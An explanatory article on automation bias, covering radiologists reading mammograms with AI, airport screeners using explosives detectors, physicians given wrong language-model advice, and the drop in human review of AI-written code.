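Newer breast-screening software rates how suspicious each region looks and often scores the whole examination, while the older tool only placed prompts. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found more cancers than standard screening by two radiologists. But in smaller studies, readers using AI missed cancers that they had found without it.

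### A simulated AI that was wrong 12 times in 40

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from a new AI product but were simulated by the researchers. Each suggestion was a category on the standard BI-RADS scale, where 1 means nothing is wrong and 5 means cancer is very likely. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

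| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

Without scores for the same radiologists working unaided, these percentages cannot show how many errors came from wrong suggestions, or whether the correct suggestions made up for them. The 12 mammograms may have been harder to classify than the others, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since inexperienced readers were more likely than more experienced readers to follow a suggestion that was too high.

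A radiologist can also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer. If a mammogram belongs in category 1 and the radiologist chooses 2, the woman is not harmed, because both categories mean no sign of cancer. If it belongs in category 4, choosing 2 may leave a cancer untreated. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation with trainee radiologists, allows for this by counting a rating as correct if it falls into the right one of three groups: benign (1 and 2), intermediate (3) or malignant (4 and 5). Dratsch and colleagues' percentages measure how often radiologists chose the right category, not how many patients would have received the wrong care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a tool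 they use every day.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent experiment in Milan, in which researchers secretly moved 30% of a real AI's recommendations up or down by one category. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, first unaided and then, at least a month later, with the AI. When the altered advice appeared before the radiologists had made their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36%. The rate was 41.7% for the two least experienced radiologists and 30% for the two most experienced. Half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a working system would be, so the 36% is not an estimate for ordinary screening.

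### The MASAI trial

Neither experiment can show whether AI makes a screening program better or worse for the women who attend it. The best evidence on that comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or screening with AI.

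In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings, which influenced where the radiologists looked.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

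| MASAI results | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

A specificity of 98.5% means that about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women were recalled unnecessarily in either group. Including the women whose cancers were found, roughly 21 per 1,000 were recalled with AI and 20 without it, so the extra cancers were found without recalling many more women.

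The main question was whether AI would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than in standard screening. The rate with AI was 12% lower (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). This is good evidence that the AI workflow was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but it does not establish that the workflow was better. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 compared with 89), but the researchers did not test these differences.

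The improvement in sensitivity is firmer, but it depends on how the trial counts misses. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

standard screening: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

(The small difference from the published 73.8% is due to rounding.) Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so about 1.2 women per 1,000 in the standard group probably had a cancer that AI-supported screening would have found but that was still undiagnosed two years later. Some of these cancers would presumably appear at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The position paper describes the extra detections as a real benefit,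 because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Other large studies favor AI, though their designs are weaker. The position paper cites two without random assignment, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study of 95 radiologists in which AI raised the detection rate of general radiologists to about that of breast specialists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, is more cautious, noting that the randomized evidence for higher detection comes from one trial, in one country, with one AI system.

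MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening program. It cannot show which of the 82 interval cancers a radiologist would have caught without the AI, because nobody read those women's mammograms both ways.

### What readers do when the AI misses a cancer

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, first had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, without AI. Each examination was read by two of the three, and a discussion settled any that either had flagged. Six weeks later, the radiologists read the same mammograms with a commercial AI from Lunit, which scored each examination and marked suspicious areas.

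With the AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI, and found 16 that they had missed, so they lost 23 overall. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The measures from signal detection theory show what changed:

without AI: d′ = 1.33, c = −0.22

with AI: d′ = 1.75, c = 0.20

The radiologists became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but they also demanded stronger evidence before recalling anyone, and overall they recalled fewer of the women with cancer. The AI's own results help to explain the stricter threshold. The researchers set the AI's cutoff to match an average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. At that setting, the AI alone detected 69% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the healthy women, and the radiologists' results moved toward those figures.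 In ordinary screening, the radiologists' threshold would already be closer to the AI's, so the drop in cancers detected might be smaller.

After seeing the AI's output, individual readers withdrew 168 flags and added only six. About a third of the withdrawn flags were for women who had cancer. Readers were more likely to wrongly defer to the AI when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when they had seen calcifications.

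Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how the AI's errors affected readers. Ten readers from Britain's screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's software. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and placed false prompts in another 14. For the cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. If these medians are close to the averages, readers missed about 61% of those cancers with the AI and 29% without it, so at least half of their misses with the AI were propagated errors.

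Unexpectedly, readers correctly passed more of the healthy women with false prompts when they could see the prompts (39%) than when they worked alone (21%). One possible reason is that each prompt came with a score, and a low score such as 10% may reassure a reader who was already worried about the same spot. In an example shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI gave suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10% to places on a normal mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did so with it.

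A stricter threshold for recall would explain both this change and the 32-point drop in sensitivity. The readers all read the cases without AI first, so some of the change could also have come from rereading the same films. A comparison with the cancers that the AI marked correctly would help show whether the readers were responding specifically to missing prompts.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one place) per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected. That may be part of the explanation, but a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found alone. Some readers probably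 looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

An earlier eye-tracking study found a similar change in search but a better overall result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With the AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast's area instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the region that contained the cancer. Their AUC, the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The researchers call this a more efficient search. That is true when the AI has marked the right place, but a reader who looks less at unmarked tissue is less likely to find a cancer there.

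There is some evidence that readers are more skeptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already annotated. The odds that they overturned a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them the source of the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

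However, the extra corrections were mainly of false alarms. The second reader can examine and reject a box that the AI has drawn in error, but the AI draws no box around a cancer it misses. The AI and the human first readers had almost the same sensitivity, 83.6% and 84.3%. The second reading raised sensitivity to 85.2% when the AI had gone first and to 90.7% when a radiologist had. That difference amounts to only about ten readings, so it could be due to chance, but unchecked AI misses would produce a difference in the same direction.

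### How a better average can include more propagated errors

MASAI's favorable results and the drop Taib and colleagues measured are compatible, because the AI can help with many cancers and do harm with a few. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the AI misses 100 of the cancers. At the British readers' median rates, a reader working alone would find 71 of those 100, and a reader with the AI would find 39, a loss of 32. If the AI's prompts help the reader find an extra 5% of the other 900 cancers, the gain is 45. The reader finds 13 more cancers overall, which would rightly count as an improvement in a trial, even though 32 women would have been better off without the AI.

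With these figures, the AI would stop helping if it missed more than about 13.5% of the cancers. The 5% is invented, and the sensitivities come from 14 unusual cases, so the example shows only that the two findings can both be true.

The way MASAI divided the work may have limited the damage. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, examined the same version of the software. That version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and two radiologists would have read all of those under MASAI's rules. But it gave the top score to only 45% of the interval cancers, which are harder to find. Just one radiologist would have read the rest, with no second radiologist to prompt another look.

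Hiding the AI's output from readers avoids this kind of influence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so a low score could not make them search less carefully. If the score was high, the case could go to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. This arrangement still needs two radiologists for every woman, so it loses most of the time saved in MASAI.

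### Slow and partial feedback

Readers might learn when to distrust an AI if they found out promptly about its mistakes. Further tests soon reveal false alarms and confirm the cancers that readers and the AI find together. But a missed cancer may not come to light until the woman notices a lump or attends her next screening, often two years later. Even the MASAI researchers, who set out to count interval cancers, did not publish the full count until January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial.

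An interval cancer may not reveal a mistake. If it was not visible at screening, it is weak evidence of whether the reader was right to trust the AI. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in 82 cases (69%). The other 37 were potential misses.

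Each reader has few cases from which to learn whether the AI is missing cancers. A British reader who examines 5,000 women in a year would, at MASAI's rates, see about 32 cancers found at screening. About eight more women would develop interval cancers over the next two years, and if the Swiss proportion holds, two or three of their mammograms would show something in retrospect. If the AI deteriorated and that number doubled to five, the reader could easily attribute the increase to chance. This rough estimate combines figures from three countries, but no plausible correction would give the reader many informative cases.

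Feedback from the cancers that screening finds can also mislead. In the Norwegian data, a newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of those cancers, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, at 44.5%. A reader who judged the update by the cancers she found herself would see a clear improvement, although the software was no better at flagging the ones that screening had missed.

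A clinic cannot rely on published figures to know how accurate its AI will be. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average AUC of AI working alone at about 0.89, but estimates that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. Performance can also change after installation. In an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change caused by a software update to the AI or the mammography machine. Filippo Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, thinks that any course on medical imaging AI should answer the question "how would I notice that this tool is failing". In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he suggests that readers write down every disagreement with the AI, so that after a year they have a record of where it fails.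 The record would be useful for false alarms and for cancers that only the reader caught, but it would leave out cases in which both were wrong.

A second kind of scan can expose some misses much sooner. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial among women whose mammograms looked normal but whom an AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an MRI scan than among those who did not. MRI is a largely independent check because it does not use the X-ray image that the reader and the AI examined. But only women with a high AI score qualified for the scan, so it could not reveal cancers in women the AI had wrongly rated as low risk.

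## Airport baggage screening with automatic explosives detection

Airport security screeners, like mammogram readers, search X-ray images for something that is rarely there. They work much faster, since many airports allow only 15 seconds per bag, and they look for guns, knives and bombs at the same time. A screener who suspects a threat sends the bag for a second search, where a colleague opens it or tests it for traces of explosives.

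Newer X-ray machines include a detector that draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. In one Swiss experiment with well-hidden bombs, professional screeners overruled about half of the detector's correct alarms. Screeners working with the detector found fewer bombs than the detector had marked.

### Why explosives are harder to confirm than guns

A gun is dense and has a familiar shape, so a screener can usually confirm one by looking at it. A complete bomb can be recognizable too, because screeners learn in training to spot its power source, trigger, detonator and explosive charge, which are usually connected by wires. A bare explosive has none of the other parts and often looks like harmless organic material, but it is still a threat because a passenger could add the rest after the checkpoint. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019), a newsletter from a Zurich research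 center that also supplies training software for screeners, shows a bag with three red frames, only one of which contains an explosive.

The National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) describes explosives detectors as sensing a physical or chemical property of an object from a distance. The screener sees only the image, and looking longer may not reveal what a shapeless mass is made of. The second search is a more independent check because it examines the bag itself.

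### What screeners did with the alarms

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested 100 certified screeners from an international airport. Each screener judged 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife. The researchers built every threat into an electronic device, such as a laptop, speakerphone or kettle, which tends to hide the parts of a bomb.

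The simulated detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs, a hit rate (sensitivity) of 75%. It also gave 34 false alarms, on 9% of the images without a bomb. The screeners knew these rates and had practiced on 56 images with feedback. One group saw the electronics in separate trays, as most airports require, and another saw them inside packed bags. A third group saw the trays without a detector.

| Screeners with the detector | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
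|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms overruled | 42% | 54% |
| Bombs missed when the detector was silent | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| All bombs found (calculated from the rows above) | 54% | 39% |

The detector was still worth having for trays, since screeners who used it found significantly more bombs than those without it. But they also flagged nearly twice as many harmless images, and they would have found even more bombs by accepting every alarm. The detector had no clear effect on how well they found guns and knives.

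Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses on unmarked bombs to screeners relying too much on the absence of an alarm. That is probably part of the explanation, but screeners also dismissed 54% of the marked bombs in bags as harmless, despite the red frame around them, so they may often have been unable to recognize a bomb. The experiment had no group that searched packed bags without a detector, so it cannot show how many of the misses were errors passed on from the detector.

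The researchers also suggest that screeners overruled more correct alarms in packed bags because true alarms were harder to recognize there. Signal detection theory points to a different explanation. Screeners accepted 58% of correct alarms and 13% of false ones for trays, compared with 46% and 8% for bags:

trays: d′ = 1.33, c = 0.46

bags: d′ = 1.30, c = 0.75

The screeners told correct alarms from false ones about equally well in both conditions, but they demanded more evidence when the electronics were in bags, much as mammogram readers did when they used a prompting tool. This reading is tentative because the difference between 13% and 8% was not statistically significant. If the true rates were equal, the screeners would have been worse at telling correct alarms from false ones when the electronics were in bags.

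Screeners do much better when they can see the parts of a bomb. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analyzed results from 99 screeners who used a detector with the same 75% hit rate and a 7% false alarm rate. Each of the three groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed. Bombs were nearly three times as common in these images as in the 2022 experiment, which may have made screeners more willing to report them, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

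In the 2025 experiment, a false alarm could also lead screeners to miss a different threat. In two of the groups, some false alarms appeared on images that had a knife or gun elsewhere. Those groups' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower than that of the group whose false alarms were all on harmless bags. Screeners may stop searching once they have checked the area framed by the alarm, and CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) advises them to inspect the whole image after every alarm. But distraction by the frame may not fully explain the drop, which was about the same in both groups even though half of the knives shared an image with a false alarm in one group and only a quarter did in the other.

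### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airport screens 100,000 bags, 10 of which contain explosives. Its detector marks 90% of explosives and only 5% of harmless bags, which is better than any detector in these experiments. It therefore marks 9 of the 10 bags with explosives and about 5,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones:

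share of alarms that are correct = 9 / (9 + 5,000) = 0.18%

Only about one alarm in 560 (0.18%) is correct. This share, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how rare the threat is. Halving the number of false alarms would raise it to just 0.36%.

A screener at this airport who looks at 500 bags a shift sees about 25 false alarms a shift, but a correct one only about once in 22 shifts, after more than 500 false ones. Dismissing an alarm keeps the line moving and is almost always right, and if she dismisses a real explosive, she probably won't find out at the time. Dismissing alarms can easily become a habit, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. People who study pilots' responses to false terrain warnings worry about it too. If the screener dismissed every alarm without looking, she would be right 99.8% of the time but would let through all nine explosives the detector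 had marked.

The detector is also nearly always right when it leaves a bag unmarked. Of about 95,000 unmarked bags, only one contains an explosive. A screener who searches those bags less carefully will therefore almost never be wrong, but her own search matters most for the one bag the detector missed.

For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness. The detector in the 2022 experiment was right about 90% of the images. A detector that never gave an alarm would have been right about 96%, because only 16 of the 384 images contained a bomb.

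Airports expose screeners to more threats by inserting stored images of prohibited items into the X-rays of real bags and by sending testers through with simulated weapons. As a result, 1% to 2% of the images screeners see contain a simulated explosive, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). At 1.5%, about one in five of the hypothetical detector's alarms would be correct if it marked simulated explosives as reliably as real ones.

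Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested how 122 screeners responded to detectors that differed in how often their alarms were correct. The images contained guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of alarms screeners accepted |
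|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were correct, but they did not always accept the right ones. With the first detector, they overruled about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, the threat that was hardest to recognize. They still accepted correct alarms more often than false ones. They also found 79% to 88% of the complete bombs, even with the detector that marked only 21% of them.

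The rates in the table imply that about 9% of the images contained explosives. If only 1.5% had contained them, as at an airport that tests its screeners, about 6% of the first detector's alarms would have been correct. Screeners who adjusted to that figure would presumably accept far fewer alarms than they did in the experiment, so they could overrule more than half of the correct alarms at work.

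### How easy mistakes undermine trust

False alarms may do more damage when they occur on cases the operator finds easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two experiments in which participants looked for targets with an imperfect aid. In the first, the aid missed either easy targets or difficult ones. In the second, it produced either misses or false alarms, either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult ones. In both experiments, participants who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

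The tasks that are hard for a machine may differ from those that are hard for a person. People naturally judge an aid as they would a colleague, though, and a colleague who fails at an easy task will probably fail at a harder one. Suppose a detector often marks cheese because its material resembles an explosive. A screener who recognizes the cheese at once sees an obvious mistake. When the detector later marks a shapeless mass inside a laptop, she may reject the alarm, although this is where she most needs its help. Like a mammogram reader who misses a cancer, she rarely finds out promptly that she was wrong, so the detector's obvious mistakes count for more in her opinion of it.

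Distrust is a less certain explanation for what professional screeners do. In the 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues asked 59 screeners how much they trusted the detector, and their answers did not significantly predict how often they accepted its alarms. In the 2025 experiment, trust averaged about 3 on a 7-point scale in every group, whichever kind of false alarm the screeners had seen. The rarity of correct alarms has more direct support as an explanation, because screeners' acceptance of alarms changed when the 2020 experiment varied how rare correct alarms were.

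Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson suggest telling operators specifically what an aid is bad at, so that they can better decide when to follow its advice over their own judgment. A later baggage-screening experiment, *Some cues are more equal than others*, gives some reason to doubt that this helps. Explaining the aid's failures to half of the participants made them slower and did not improve their detection.

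### Clearing alarms by eye or searching every marked bag

Some countries let the screener clear an alarm after looking at the image. In most countries, according to CASRA, every marked bag gets a second search whatever the screener thinks. The table applies the screeners' average responses in the 2022 experiment to both procedures. It assumes that the second search finds every bomb and that screeners treat unmarked bags the same way under both.

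| Calculated from the 2022 experiment | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs caught if screeners may clear alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs caught if every marked bag is searched | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless items searched if screeners may clear alarms | 9% | 4% |
| Harmless items searched if every marked bag is searched | 18% | 13% |

For packed bags, searching every marked bag would catch about twice as many bombs but add about nine searches per 100 harmless bags. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared the two procedures directly, using screeners from two airports. Detection was better with automatic referral, but there were slightly more false alarms. The detector helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, while it also helped those with less than a year in the job find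 many more complete bombs.

Whether an airport can search every bag that its explosives detector marks depends on the detector's false alarm rate. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of bags but cites simulations in which an airport could search 5% without extra staff. Older detectors give false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags. Newer detectors, which use computed tomography to build a three-dimensional image, may do so on fewer than 5%. This strengthens the case for automatically sending marked bags to be searched.

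Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions when fewer than half of a detector's alarms are correct, which would almost always be the case at a real checkpoint. CASRA's account of the experiment specifies that screeners should send every marked bag to a second search. The recommendation is sound for bombs that screeners cannot recognize, but it matters less for bombs with visible parts, most of which the screeners in the 2025 experiment found either way.

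Automatic referral also passes the problem of false alarms to the person who does the second search. In the invented airport, that person would open about 560 marked bags for every one that contained an explosive, and might become careless too, although they would have better evidence than an image. Huegli and colleagues counted a bomb as found once the screener flagged the image, so their experiments do not show how well the second search works after hundreds of false alarms.

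Automatic referral also does not catch explosives that the detector fails to mark, and the researchers advise screeners to keep looking for bombs in unmarked bags. The industry is moving toward a procedure that would end that search. In April 2026, Smiths Detection (2026), which makes X-ray scanners, announced European certification for software that detects prohibited items automatically, and said this cleared the way for "alarm-only screening". If screeners look only at images with an alarm, the X-ray check will miss every threat that the software misses.

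## Language-model answers that the user cannot check

Someone who doubts an answer from a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, often can't check it the way a screener can check an explosives alarm by having a colleague open the bag. A wrong answer can be as fluent, confidently worded and clearly reasoned as a right one. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard for them to spot.

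*Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it reviewed did not test the idea directly. There is better evidence on the simpler question of whether wrong answers mislead professionals.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group anyone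 was in, scored the results.

| Average per physician | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had unaltered advice. If the second group matched the first group on those cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the second group never saw the wrong advice.

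The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes were propagated errors. Correct advice may have raised the first group's scores, in which case part of the gap reflects the lack of that help rather than harm from wrong advice.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Those who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The others could evidently have done better with the cues, so a lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain why they accepted wrong advice.

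Three language models from different families gave the ratings. The researchers had planted the errors, so the models had no particular reason to make the same ones. They might be worse at catching an error that ChatGPT made by itself, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

Both trials used written cases, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most of the randomized evidence also comes from written cases. A physician with a real patient could ask another question or order a test to get evidence that does not depend on the model.

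### Mistakes the model made by itself

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that arose naturally rather than planted ones. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Because each physician answered every question before and after seeing CORA's answer, the errors that passed from CORA to physicians can be counted individually.

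| Correct answers, calculated from the published counts | Before seeing CORA's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |
| All 736 decisions | 71% | 83% |

The physicians were right and CORA was wrong in 48 decisions, and in 17 of these the physicians abandoned their right answer. Those 17 propagated errors are about 13% of the 128 wrong final answers. The share could be higher in everyday use, where people often read the machine's answer before forming their own.

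In 15 of the 17 reversals, the physician had judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer. Physicians kept their right answer in 8 of 23 decisions when they saw such support, compared with 23 of 25 when they did not. But a supporting citation was real evidence that CORA was right. Physicians saw support for CORA's answer in 144 decisions where either their first answer or CORA's was right, but not both, and CORA was right in 121 of them. A physician who switched to CORA's answer every time would have made all 23 possible propagated errors and still have had more right answers overall.

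CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, while physicians using it were right in 82.6%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials of unaltered advice from stronger models, which show a similar pattern. Access to a model improved physicians' performance in two of the trials, but physicians with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of the three.

Citations make an answer easier to verify because the relevant source is already on the screen, but they are not an independent check. CORA chose both the sources and the answer, so misreading the question can affect both. To test the answer properly, the physician would have to look for sources that CORA had not selected. Reading the model's reasoning has a similar weakness. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that revealing the reasoning did not reduce the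 harm from biased answers, although the estimates were extremely imprecise.

The citation result comes from 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so wrong answers with apparent support may have been more convincing in other ways. CORA's answers in this experiment came from an older open-weight model, Llama 4 Scout. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but physicians might be less ready to question them.

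### Confidence that does not track accuracy

Unlike the physicians, who could draw on their training, most of the 301 participants in Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues' *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) had no expertise in the questions. Participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, a probability they calculated from its internal scores. Users do not normally see this probability.

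They measured two gaps. The first concerns calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. Answers are sorted into bands by confidence, and the error is an average over the bands:

calibration error = sum of (share of answers in band × |average confidence − share correct|)

If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. For all three models tested, this error was much larger for people than for the model. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

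The second gap concerns discrimination, or whether people are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. AUC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| AUC | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
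| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal scores contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to the reader.

A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version). This tests the worry about fluency almost directly, although a longer explanation is not necessarily more fluent.

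People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the wording was "sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

However, the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they gave a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those same cases. An "I am not sure" in the model's answer can help a user detect a likely error, but these users did not know enough to correct it.

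The size of the overconfidence depends on the questions. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models would answer far more of these questions correctly, so high confidence would be better justified, but it would not help a user pick out the remaining errors.

### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

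Programmers who review code usually know enough to check it but may not have time. At most software companies, a developer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, output per developer had doubled, and the company labeled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

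The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The table scales these shares by the growth in volume.

| Approximate number of changes, for every 100 before the mandate | Before | April 2026 |
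|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number that went through without a human comment roughly quadrupled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the table does not show exactly how much checking was lost.

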